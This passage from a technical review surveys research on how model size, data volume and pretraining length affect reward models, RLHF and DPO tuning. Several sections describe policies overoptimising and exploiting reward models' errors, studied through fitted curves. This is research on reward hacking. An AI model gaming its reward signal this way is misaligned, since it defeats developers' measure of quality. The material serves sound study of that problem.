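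### The first two thousand comparisons

Neither formula describes what happens with very little data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested smaller datasets and found that larger reward models needed nearly as many comparisons as smaller ones before they did noticeably better than guessing. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size from 3M to 3B parameters had a loss close to that of guessing. Beyond that point, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

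To avoid paying for human labels, the OpenAI team used Ouyang and colleagues' 6B reward model instead. This "gold" model scored two responses to each prompt, and the team always labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. The team then trained smaller "proxy" models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. The labels contained no random disagreement, so noise cannot explain the slow start.

A shortage of updates cannot explain it either. When Gao and colleagues trained for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one, the reward model was no better at selecting responses that the gold model scored highly. One pass over four times as many comparisons produced a substantially better reward model.

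This differs from what Lin and colleagues found for demonstrations, where stronger models needed fewer examples to get past the flat part of the loss curve. Perhaps reward models of all sizes need a similar number of comparisons to train the scoring layer, which replaces the language model's output layer and starts from random values. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

According to a footnote, the result contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be an artefact of this setup. Loss near the guessing level can also hide some learning. A model that is right 60% of the time, and assigns 60% probability to each of its choices, has a loss of 0.67 nats, only 0.02 below guessing. But the responses selected by these reward models showed the same slow start, so the loss measure alone does not explain the flat stretch.

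The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect a large reward model to learn a new set of preferences from a few hundred comparisons, unless it has already been trained on preferences.

### Larger models gain less on some tests

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, directly compared the gains from each doubling of the data and found smaller gains in larger models. They trained reward models based on OPT 350M, TinyLlama 1B and Llama 2 7B on four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons, including Bai and colleagues' conversations. On all four, the 7B model gained less accuracy per doubling than the smaller models did.

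The three models come from different families, so the 7B model's pretraining could explain part of the result. Disagreement among labels may also contribute, because it limits how accurate any model can be. A model that starts with higher accuracy has less room to improve, and its curve should flatten first even if it learns just as well from each comparison. Shen and colleagues tested accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same dataset, where this limit applies.

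The dataset mattered as much as the size. SafeRLHF, a collection of comparisons about harmful requests, gave the largest average gains. They ranged from 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling depending on the model, more than twice the 1.1 points on Reddit summaries. Datasets also differ in when they stop being useful. Shen and colleagues contrast the 64,000 comparisons in the summarisation study with Meta's work on Llama 2, where reward-model accuracy was still rising with 2.9 million.

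Adding comparisons helped much less reliably on RewardBench, a test with comparisons from other sources, where it often brought no improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy. In one case, 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from Bai and colleagues' dataset. A developer who wants a reward model for a particular purpose may therefore reduce the number of comparisons needed far more by choosing the right ones than by doubling the model size.

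Small models may also need more carefully chosen comparisons. Shen and colleagues built training sets from pairs whose two responses differed clearly in content, and compared them with random samples of the same size. The clearer pairs often helped the 350M model but made little difference at 1B and above. If this holds more widely, choosing the data well would narrow the gap between the number of comparisons small and large models need.

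The team also tested how well each model coped with bad labels by reversing 30% of them. The 7B base model held on to the smallest share of its peak accuracy on all four datasets, though the difference was tiny on one of them. On Bai and colleagues' data, it kept 78.9%, while the 350M and 1B models kept 88.6% and 90.1%. One might conclude that larger models are more prone to memorise wrong labels. But the chat version of the same 7B model kept 92.7%, so size alone cannot be the cause. (Meta had already tuned the chat version on part of that dataset, which may have protected it.)

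### Larger models gain more when the answer has to be right

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger experiment from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, found that the effect of model size depends on what the test measures. The team collected 15 million comparisons from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Each comparison paired two answers to the same question, and the one with more net votes counted as preferred. The team trained Qwen2.5 models from 1.5B to 72B parameters for one pass over this data and measured their loss on twelve other test sets.

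Some tests were adversarial, pairing a good response with one that either contained a planted factual error or was well written but off topic. Loss on these tests fell steadily with more data at every model size.

Other tests used maths, coding, science or checkable instructions, and the reward model had to score the objectively correct response higher. With more data, the larger models improved on more of these benchmarks, while the smaller ones improved little or not at all. This is the clearest evidence that a larger reward model can learn more from a comparison. A likely reason is that a model that cannot tell whether a proof is valid can learn little from readers' preference for it.

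Neither more data nor a larger model clearly improved results on tests of subjective preference, such as choices by users of a public chatbot site. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style. Some of these tests favoured longer or richer responses, but as training continued, the scores the models gave depended less on features such as length.

These flat results are compatible with the steady gains in the summarisation and helpfulness studies. Those studies trained and tested models on choices by the same group of labellers, so with more data a model could learn that group's tastes. A model cannot learn from Stack Exchange votes what chatbot users like about a chatty answer. The measure also differs. Loss penalises misplaced confidence, so it can stay flat even when accuracy improves.

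The training loss of the largest model, at 72B parameters, dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million comparisons, just as the gradients that drive its updates spiked. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model learning a better general representation of preferences, but it happened in one training run and could have had a more ordinary cause in the optimisation. Either way, a constant gain per doubling of comparisons would describe that run badly.

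Forum votes cost almost nothing compared with paid labels and can reduce the need for paid labels. Wang and colleagues further trained models that had this forum training on 7,000, 100,000 or 800,000 comparisons from human-preference datasets. The forum training helped in all three cases, and most when the later dataset was small, with gains above 10% on some tests. More forum training also brought larger benefits. As with SmolLM3's demonstrations, the number of examples in the final stage is an increasingly poor measure of how many a model has needed in total.

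### Reward models that reason

The reward models discussed so far read two responses and output scores. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to write out their reasoning before choosing the better response. For a maths or coding question, the model first solves the problem itself. For ordinary conversation, it writes a list of criteria and judges both responses against them.

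The reward models started as instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7B, 14B and 32B parameters. They were first trained to imitate about 8,700 written judgments from stronger models, then trained with reinforcement learning, earning a reward of 1 for picking the labelled response and −1 otherwise. The preference comparisons came from a general preference dataset and from collections of maths and coding problems. The 7B, 14B and 32B models averaged 73.9%, 77.8% and 81.2% across three reward-model benchmarks.

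The larger models also improved by a larger percentage over their own starting scores. This is a stronger result than a higher final score, because the larger models had less room to improve. But this gain is the total benefit of one training recipe. Chen and colleagues did not vary the number of comparisons at each size, so we can't tell whether another thousand comparisons would have helped the 32B model more than the 7B one. Three sizes are also too few to establish the linear trend that the team drew through them and extended to 72B.

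Chen and colleagues contrast their results with two earlier families of ordinary reward models in which smaller models had beaten larger ones. The reversal is less general than it sounds:

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 87.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 73.9 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 90.2 | 68.3 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Skywork, 8B | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 77.5 |
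| Skywork, 27B | 93.8 | 67.3 | 60.2 | 73.8 |

The larger InternLM2 model scored higher on two of the three benchmarks and had a lower average only because of RMB. The two Skywork models were built on different base families, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, so their difference is weak evidence about the effect of size. Even so, the table shows that a larger reward model can be clearly worse on comparisons unlike those in its training data.

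At 32B, the written judgments mattered more than the number of comparisons. Training on about 9,000 comparisons with only the final choice as a target gave an average of 76.6%, and using the full dataset raised this to 77.4%. Adding written judgments to the same 9,000 comparisons gave 79.2%. Chen and colleagues got those judgments from much stronger models, so part of this gain is distillation. A count of comparisons therefore understates how much information the model received.

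### The square root of a logarithm

A reward model's accuracy matters mainly because developers use its scores to select responses or to train a policy that produces better ones. A policy optimized too strongly for high scores starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. To test how size affects this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then tuned a policy against one and scored its responses with the other. Larger reward models were more robust. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust, whatever combination of parameters and comparisons produced it. If that is right, the trade-off rates between parameters and comparisons measured at equal loss also apply to robustness.

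Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the possible improvement in the responses themselves grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, roughly as the square root of that number's logarithm.

Their argument starts from a simplified world in which the quality of each possible response is a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses. Only a fraction p of responses are suitable for any given prompt, so the data offer information about at most 2pM suitable candidates on average. At best, a policy can pick the finest of these. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is, on average, no more than σ√(2 log m) above the mean, which leads to the limit

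improvement ≤ σ × √(2 log(1 + 2pM))

A second limit applies if the developer restricts how far the policy may move from its starting point. If K is the permitted distance in output probabilities, the improvement cannot exceed σ√(2K), however many comparisons there are. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a procedure that comes within a constant factor of these limits when M and K are large, so the slow growth is not just an artifact of loose bounds.

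If p is 1%, the limit with 10,000 comparisons is 3.26 standard deviations above the average response, and doubling the data raises it by 0.21. With a million comparisons, the limit is 4.45, and another doubling adds 0.15. A hundred times as much data raises the limit by about a third.

To test the law, the MIT team used a 70B reward model to label comparisons and trained Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of them. Each trained model then chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to a prompt. The 70B model scored the chosen responses, and the team recorded the highest average score reached at any number of candidates.

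These are the shares of variation that two candidate curves explained when the labels were noiseless and the trained model picked the best response:

| Reward model size | Square root of log M | Square root of M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4B | 97.2% | 72.1% |

At 1.7B, the square-root-log curve explained 98.9%. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root, but they barely separate the square-root-log curve from a plain logarithm like the one in Bai and colleagues' formula. The plain logarithm explained 99.0% at 0.6B, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than the square-root-log curve at that size (95.4% against 95.1%). The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of data, so a developer would make similar decisions with either.

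The close fit at 0.6B also counts against a universal threshold at 2,000 comparisons. The team fitted the curve to ten datasets evenly spaced on the square-root-log scale, so about three had 2,000 comparisons or fewer. If quality had been flat across those three and followed the law exactly afterwards, the curve could have explained only about 96% of the variation. The 4B fit explained 97.2%, which is much closer to that limit, so it is weaker evidence against a flat start.

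The results for the smallest datasets are hard to interpret, however, because every update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest run had one update and the largest had 500. Part of the improvement with more data may come from longer training, as in several of the experiments with demonstrations. Aouad and colleagues also used the same learning rate for all three model sizes, chosen after pilot runs on 75,000 comparisons.

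The same kind of curve fits all three reward models, so there is no sign that a larger one avoids diminishing returns. But a good fit does not show which model's curve is higher or steeper, so it cannot show which model needs fewer comparisons.

In this theory, size could matter through p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a rough measure of how well comparisons for one prompt carry over to others. If a larger model generalises better, it might behave as though p were higher, although they do not develop this idea. Doubling p has exactly the same effect on the limit as doubling M, so a model with twice the p would need half as many comparisons to reach any given quality. It would also gain slightly less from the next doubling of comparisons. In the example above, going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons adds 0.21 standard deviations when p is 1% and 0.19 when p is 2%.

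## Do larger models gain more or less from preference tuning?

When policies of different sizes train against the same reward model, the larger ones tend to gain less in overall quality and reasoning. They do better when the reward model grows with the policy, and with direct methods such as DPO, where the policy acts as its own reward model. Nearly all this evidence concerns the total improvement from one round of tuning, so it is a poor guide to how much another thousand preference comparisons would add at each size.

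### The 1.3B model that beat GPT-3

In the best-known size comparison, Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 at 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters, first on demonstrations and then on preferences. Labellers preferred the tuned 1.3B model's answers to those of the untuned 175B model, even when the larger model's prompt included solved examples.

Untuned models often continue a prompt instead of answering it, and tuning fixes this with little computation. Training the 175B-parameter assistant with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

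The comparison between the tuned 1.3B model and the untuned 175B model shows that tuning raised the smaller model's Bradley-Terry score by more than a 135-fold increase in size did without tuning. It doesn't show whether tuning helps small models more than large ones. The tuned 175B model beat its untuned version 85% of the time, a gain of about 1.7, but the gain at 1.3B could be larger or smaller.

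The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. When the untuned 175B model had solved examples in its prompt, the tuned version's win rate fell to 71%, a gain of 0.9 in log-odds. A better prompt alone therefore provided about half of the apparent benefit of tuning at 175B. Both gains also include the effect of fine-tuning on demonstrations, so preference tuning accounts for only part of them.

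### Side effects on other abilities

Preference tuning can make a model worse at things it could already do, a loss often called the alignment tax. Bai and colleagues looked for it with seven tests. Four were exam-style, covering general knowledge (MMLU) and science (OpenBookQA and the easy and hard versions of ARC). The other three tested how well the model could pick the most sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag), predict a passage's last word (LAMBADA), and recall facts (TriviaQA).

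After RLHF, the small models' average accuracy fell, which the team called a severe tax. At 13B and 52B, accuracy rose when the prompt had no solved examples and stayed about the same when it did. TriviaQA was the only test on which the large models did not improve. They also improved on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the gain grew with model size. The team warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones.

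Some of the damage to the small policies may have come from less accurate reward scores rather than from the policies' own size. According to Gao and colleagues, the Anthropic team scaled up the reward model together with the policy. If that applies to these runs, the small policies were trained with smaller, less accurate reward models.

Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, trained all three policies against one 6B reward model, and the largest policy still showed the alignment tax. This table shows score changes calculated from their published results. "Base" is untuned GPT-3, and "instruction" is GPT-3 tuned only on demonstrations.

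| Test | Base to preference, 1.3B | 6B | 175B | Instruction to preference, 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, % true and informative | +33.1 | +38.8 | +50.1 | +25.7 | +32.1 | +48.1 |
| HellaSwag, % correct | −4.2 | −2.7 | −3.8 | −2.1 | −2.6 | −1.0 |
| SQuADv2, word overlap | −6.6 | −11.2 | −20.6 | +8.5 | +0.9 | −14.0 |
| DROP, word overlap | −3.0 | −7.6 | −14.5 | +1.4 | −0.9 | −2.7 |
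| French to English, phrase overlap | −10.8 | −9.8 | −14.8 | −5.7 | −8.0 | −12.7 |

SQuADv2 and DROP contain questions about passages, and DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic. On both, the drop in score from base to preference-tuned model grew with model size. HellaSwag, the only test in this table that is also among Bai and colleagues' seven ability tests, shows a small drop with no clear trend with size.

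The format of the tests could explain much of the disagreement between the two teams. SQuADv2 and DROP score answers by their word overlap with short reference answers, so a tuned model that replies in full sentences loses points even when it is right. Most of Bai and colleagues' tests have the model choose among given answers, which doesn't penalise a chatty style. On SQuADv2, the untuned 175B GPT-3 model started 12 points ahead of the 1.3B one, but all three sizes scored between 44 and 47 after preference tuning, so the largest model lost the most.

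The effect of model size also depends on the training recipe. When Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement-learning updates, the 175B model lost 4.5 points on SQuADv2 instead of 20.6. The 1.3B model still lost 6.5, so the largest model now lost the least on that test. On HellaSwag, the same change turned the losses into gains that rose with model size, from 0.3 to 1.7 to 2.6 points, as Bai and colleagues' results would suggest. But on DROP, the 175B model still lost 12.3 points, while the 1.3B model lost only 3.0.

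The right-hand half of the table comes closer to isolating preference tuning, though imperfectly, because the team started reinforcement learning from a more lightly tuned model than the one they tested as their instruction-tuned baseline. Preference tuning helped the larger models more on TruthfulQA and hurt them more on SQuADv2, DROP and translation. The same training may have changed the larger models' behaviour more, which would explain both the larger gains and the larger losses.

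Even the result on truthfulness depends on the prompt. The scores in the table come from a prompt with six sample questions and answers. A second version added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. With that instruction, the gain over the base model was 57.1 points at 1.3B and 34.6 at 175B, the reverse of the order in the table. The tuned 175B model gave a true answer 94% of the time, but 36% of its answers were true but uninformative, compared with 2% at 1.3B. The larger model may have scored lower because it followed the instruction more closely.

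The team's toxicity tests give another view of instruction following. A model completes a sentence after an instruction to be polite and respectful, or after one to use "maximally biased and offensive language". An automated rater then scores the toxicity of the result from 0 to 1. If a model ignores the instruction, the two scores will be about the same. These are the differences between them:

| Model | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
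|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Preference-tuned | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Preference tuning barely changed how the 1.3B model responded to these instructions, but it made the 6B and 175B models far more responsive, mostly by making them more offensive when asked to be. This is some evidence that preference tuning increases obedience more in larger models, even with a fixed reward model. However, the evidence comes from a single pair of instructions, and nearly all of the increase with model size occurs between 1.3B and 6B.

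### One reward model for every policy

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of policy size more directly, again with a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They tuned a 1.2B and a 6B policy against the same 12M proxy reward model. The 6B policy started with a higher gold score and gained less before its score peaked.

The larger policy was no quicker to find and exploit the proxy's mistakes. Both policies peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. The 6B policy moved less far in the same number of updates. The team tried only two policy sizes and said they might have missed some trends.

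In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tuned policies across a wider range of sizes, from 9B to about 200B parameters, and averaged the improvement on MATH (competition problems), LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA (difficult science questions). With a 32B reward model, the average gain fell steadily from 4.4% for the 9B policy to 1.9% for the 200B one. Gains also fell with policy size when the reward model had 200B parameters.

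These gains are in reasoning, and the reward models were trained on both preference comparisons and labels marking solutions as correct or incorrect. The same decline may not occur in conversation. On AlignBench, a Chinese test of assistant behaviour, the 9B policy did better with a 9B reward model than with a 32B one. Hou and colleagues suspected that the larger reward model had overfitted to noise in the preference labels.

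Adding prompts didn't improve the returns much either. The team collected more than 200,000 prompts for training the policy, but scores on most reasoning tests rose quickly at first and then almost stopped, even though the reward kept climbing. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a method for selecting prompts before reinforcement learning begins. Raising the share of newly collected data used from 10% to 20% or 50% made overall performance noticeably worse, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts. Prompts selected with a small model also helped a larger one beat its baseline, so a small model can do at least some of the data selection.

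### Is the reward model holding larger policies back?

One possible explanation for the smaller gains is that larger policies start out better, so they have less to gain. Another is that the reward model may be too inaccurate to tell a strong policy's best answers from its good ones. Hou and colleagues favoured the second, although they also thought the optimisation method might be at fault.

A simple model shows how the two explanations interact. Suppose that the quality of a policy's answers to a prompt is normally distributed with standard deviation s, and that the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent normal error with standard deviation e. If we sample n answers and keep the one with the highest score, the average improvement in quality is

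gain = c × s² / √(s² + e²)

where c depends only on n and is about 1.77 for 16 answers. This follows from a result that Gao and colleagues prove about selecting on noisy scores. Reinforcement learning does more than choose among a policy's existing answers, but it faces the same difficulty of separating quality from error.

Suppose a larger policy is more consistent, so that s is 0.5 instead of 1.

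| Reward model's error, e | Gain when s = 1 | Gain when s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.39 |

The more consistent policy gains half as much as the less consistent one with a perfect reward model, but less than a third as much with a noisy one, because error makes up more of the difference between its answers' scores. Both explanations can therefore be true at once, and an inaccurate reward model reduces a consistent policy's gains by a larger proportion.

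Hou and colleagues' results show that the reward model limits the gain. For a 9B policy trained on four sampled answers per prompt, the average improvement on the three reasoning tests was 2.8 points with a 9B reward model and 4.5 with a 32B one. With sixteen answers per prompt, the improvements were 3.9 and 4.8 points. Comparing policies using a fixed 32B reward model therefore favours the small one, because the reward model is more than three times the size of the 9B policy but less than a sixth of the size of the 200B policy.

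The difference between policy sizes remained with larger reward models, both when Hou and colleagues used a 200B reward model and when Gao and colleagues replaced their 12M proxy reward model with a 3B one. The optimisation method is another plausible cause. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, picking the best of several answers with the reward model improved results much more than training the policy on the same number of answers, so the reward model could evidently recognise better answers than the policy learned to write.

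A higher starting score probably explains some of the decline, but it would have to be very high to explain all of it. The 9B policy averaged 32.3% on the three reasoning tests before reinforcement learning, so its gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its errors. The 200B policy's gain of 1.9 points would have removed the same share only if it had started at about 71%. The gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiment has no maximum, so a score limit didn't hold back the 6B policy, though its answers could still have been harder to improve.

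### Tuning directly on comparisons

DPO has no separate reward model that could lag behind the policy. It treats the policy's own probabilities as a reward:

r = β × log(π/π₀)

As in the RLHF penalty, π is the response's current probability and π₀ is its probability before preference tuning. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' rewards. Because DPO computes these rewards from the policy's own probabilities, a larger policy is also a larger reward model, so comparing model sizes under DPO differs considerably from Gao and colleagues' experiment.

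Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tuned Pythia models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They tried seven values of β at each size and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. They also tried two variants of DPO. If x is the difference in reward between the two responses, the three losses are:

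| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^−x) |
| IPO | (x − 1)² |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − x) |

DPO's loss keeps falling as x grows, so training always pushes the two responses further apart. IPO penalises differences both above and below 1, and SLiC stops pushing the responses apart once the difference reaches 1.

With all three methods, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from its starting point, then fell. This over-optimisation, which also occurs when a policy exploits a separate reward model, can begin early. In 6.9B runs with a weak penalty on distance, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of the comparisons, and training on the rest made the models worse on average.

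At the same values of β, the 1B model moved much further from its starting point, showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately and scored well below both larger models. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none with IPO. In this experiment, larger models benefited more from a full pass over the same comparisons.

The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning suggests why. They measured distance as d, the square root of the change in the policy's output probabilities, and found that the gold score followed

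R = d × (a − b × log d)

This score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b × d. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the peak is 1.36 at a distance of 2.7. If b falls to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 at a distance of 4.5. Gao and colleagues found that b fell as the reward model grew, while a stayed about the same. Changing the policy's size left the peak at almost the same distance. If a larger DPO policy behaves like a larger reward model, its win rate should peak higher and later, which is roughly what happened with the Pythia models.

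Rafailov and colleagues found that this formula also fits the win rates from direct methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in d². But a quadratic in d fits about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. The link between size and b in DPO is also only an inference from the reinforcement-learning results.

Size also affected what the models learned from the comparisons. Response length alone predicted much more of the variation in implied reward for the 1B model than for the larger two. When the better summary in a comparison happens to be longer, a small model may learn mostly to write longer summaries. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation in the 2.8B model, so length can't be the only cause.

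Another part of the problem is that DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and two comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. The loss is lowest when these two responses are equally likely. Giving each a probability of 50% achieves this, but so does moving nearly all the probability to the third response, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so training can lower the loss while making responses nobody has judged more likely.

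For the same reason, a DPO policy's accuracy at judging responses is a poor predictor of how well it writes. Among Pythia models of the same size, those that more often gave the preferred response a higher implied reward did not reliably have higher win rates. With IPO, accuracy and win rate rose together only because larger models did better on both. The savings in comparisons calculated earlier for reward models assume that equal accuracy is equally useful, so they may not apply to direct tuning.

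The evidence on direct methods is narrow. The size comparison stops at 6.9B and covers one summarisation task, judged by GPT-4. Over-optimisation also appeared in a 2B Gemma model and on Bai and colleagues' conversations, which suggests that the problem is general. Those checks did not compare sizes, so they can't confirm that larger models suffer less from it.

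## Does longer pretraining make a base model easier or harder to tune?

So far, a larger model has meant one with more parameters. Developers can also train the same number of parameters on more text, and they have trained some small models on very large amounts. By a common estimate, about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of pretraining compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. This is an inefficient use of pretraining compute, but it produces a good base model that takes little compute to run.

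More pretraining tokens seem to reduce the number of demonstrations a model needs, though by much less than more parameters do. In small models, very long pretraining can also make tuning more destructive, leaving the tuned model worse than one tuned from an earlier checkpoint. The severity depends on the learning rates used in pretraining and tuning.

### What twice the text is worth

Zhang and colleagues fitted their law a second time, with the number of pretraining tokens, T, in place of model size:

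loss = A / (T^p × D^b) + E

The exponents below are for tuning with all parameters trainable, and the other columns follow from the team's fits.

| Task | p | b | Reducible loss removed by doubling pretraining tokens | Trade-off rate for tokens | Trade-off rate for model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.21 | 0.15 | 14% | 2.6 | 11 |
| English–Chinese | 0.17 | 0.14 | 11% | 2.3 | 5 |
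| Summarisation | 0.11 | 0.087 | 7% | 2.4 | 7 |

Doubling the pretraining tokens has about the same effect as multiplying the tuning data by 2.3 to 2.6, a far smaller gain than from doubling the model size. Both doublings require about the same amount of computation, since pretraining computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. A developer who cared only about needing fewer demonstrations would do better to use the extra computation to train a larger model.

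There is less evidence on the effect of pretraining tokens than on the effect of model size. All these runs used the 1B model, so they can't show whether extra text helps a larger model more. The German and summarisation runs covered 84 to 283 billion tokens, which is less than two doublings, and the Chinese runs stopped at 206 billion. Even the most heavily pretrained of these models was trained on far less text for its size than Llama 3 8B.

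To save computation, the team took checkpoints partway through a single pretraining run instead of training a new model on each amount of text. The learning rate fell from 0.01 to 0.001 during that run, so later checkpoints had seen more text and also trained at a lower rate. Lowering the rate usually improves a base model's loss by itself, which could make the extra text look more valuable than it was.

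These runs also don't establish whether a more heavily pretrained model gains less from each doubling of the demonstrations. As with model size, the answer depends on whether the law multiplies its two factors or adds them. When all parameters were trained, the additive version predicted held-out results better than the multiplicative one on German (average error 0.0048 against 0.0057) and summarisation (0.0062 against 0.0090), but slightly worse on Chinese (0.0026 against 0.0020).

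The evidence for pretraining tokens is better than the evidence for model size in one respect. Loss on German correlated much more strongly with translation quality across pretraining checkpoints (0.79 in absolute value) than across model sizes (0.18).

### Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B

Public models offer a much wider range of pretraining tokens. Llama 2 7B was trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, which is three doublings more. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned both on the same demonstrations with the same settings. The scores below come from the fits they used to compare model families.

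| Task | Llama 2 7B at 1,000 | Llama 3 8B at 1,000 | Points Llama 2 gains from doubling | Points Llama 3 gains from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 14.9 | 48.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Multihop | 17.3 | 28.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Coding | 10.4 | 36.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Conifer | 35.6 | 55.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

The newer Llama 3 8B starts far ahead of Llama 2 7B and, except on coding, gains more points from another thousand demonstrations. On maths, it reaches 35.5% with 100 examples, while Llama 2 7B reaches only 21.5% with all 7,500. Extrapolating from its curve, Llama 2 7B would need about 116,000 examples to catch up.

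The extra text probably doesn't explain the whole gap on maths. At Zhang and colleagues' rates, three doublings of pretraining tokens would replace only about a 13- to 20-fold increase in tuning data, and the gap is over a thousandfold. The comparison is rough because those rates describe loss on translation and summarisation. Meta also changed the vocabulary and parts of the architecture, and Llama 3 8B has about a billion more parameters. The mix of text changed too, and a trillion tokens rich in worked maths would surely help more with school maths problems than a trillion tokens with little maths.

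The team's results for Mistral 7B also suggest that better pretraining does not make every demonstration more valuable. After tuning on 1,000 examples, Mistral's fitted score on maths is 33%, more than double Llama 2 7B's, but its fitted score on multihop questions is 13%, below Llama 2 7B's 17%.

### The case against longer pretraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues argue in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that pretraining on more text can lead to a worse assistant. They tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining run of OLMo-1B, an open model, on conversations that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best instruction following.

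More pretraining text always improved the model before tuning, but after tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on ARC's science questions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It performed at the level of models trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of its pretraining gave no benefit after tuning. The paper calls this "catastrophic overtraining", though the decline was only 2 or 3%.

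The results were different when the team tuned the same checkpoints to answer questions about images. Scores on the image task kept rising with more pretraining, but the checkpoints pretrained for longer also lost more of some older language abilities, including everyday physical reasoning.

OLMo-1B's learning rate fell during pretraining, so its later checkpoints had the same flaw as Zhang and colleagues' checkpoints. For a cleaner test, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15M to 90M parameters, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. Each run had its own schedule, which lowered the learning rate to zero by the end.

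They began by adding random noise to the pretrained models' parameters. The same amount of noise raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, more in models that had trained on more text. At first the base model improved faster than its sensitivity to noise grew, so more pretraining still gave a better model after the noise was added. Beyond some number of tokens, the sensitivity grew faster and the result got worse. With more noise, this turning point came after fewer tokens.

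Tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. It changed the weights of heavily and lightly pretrained models by about the same amount, but it degraded the heavily pretrained models more.

The team then picked the best learning rate for each of six target tasks. Very long pretraining still eventually worsened perplexity on general web text for four of them: maths, code, judging film reviews, and entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). It worsened performance on the target task itself for only two, entailment and sorting questions by type. The evidence that heavily pretrained small models forget more is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that they are harder to train on new tasks is much weaker.

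Longer pretraining makes a base model more sensitive to tuning, but whether this harms the tuned model depends on how fast the best learning rate for tuning falls as pretraining gets longer. If it falls quickly, the smaller updates offset the added sensitivity, and both the new task and the old abilities can improve. If it falls slowly, the new task may improve while the old abilities get worse. If it stays the same, both eventually get worse.

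### Why more knowledge might be more fragile

Springer and colleagues explain the growing sensitivity with a toy network that has two layers and only linear operations. It learns to imitate a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs by picking up the mapping's patterns one at a time, strongest first. Pattern n has strength σₙ. Once the network has learned a pattern, noise in the parameters can distort it, which is not true of a pattern it never learned. With noise of variance γ² and a network of width d, learning pattern n changes the error after noise by at least

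(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ

If 2dγ² is 1, learning a pattern of strength 3 lowers the error by at most 6, while learning one of strength 0.5 raises it by at least 0.25. The network learns the weakest patterns last, so at some point each new one raises the error.

Tuning on a different task has a similar effect in the toy network. It changes the strengths of patterns the network learned in pretraining and leaves the unlearned ones at zero, so it can disrupt more patterns in a network that has learned more. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained parameters delays the turning point but makes the network worse at the new task.

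The theory makes forgetting in large language models plausible, but a developer can't use it to work out how many pretraining tokens are too many. It assumes that the new task differs enough from pretraining, and there is no obvious way to measure the difference between, say, web text and a set of polite answers. The experiments compare checkpoints on the same tuning data, so they can't show whether a heavily pretrained model would need more demonstrations to reach a given score, or whether more demonstrations would help at all.

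### Tokens or learning rate?

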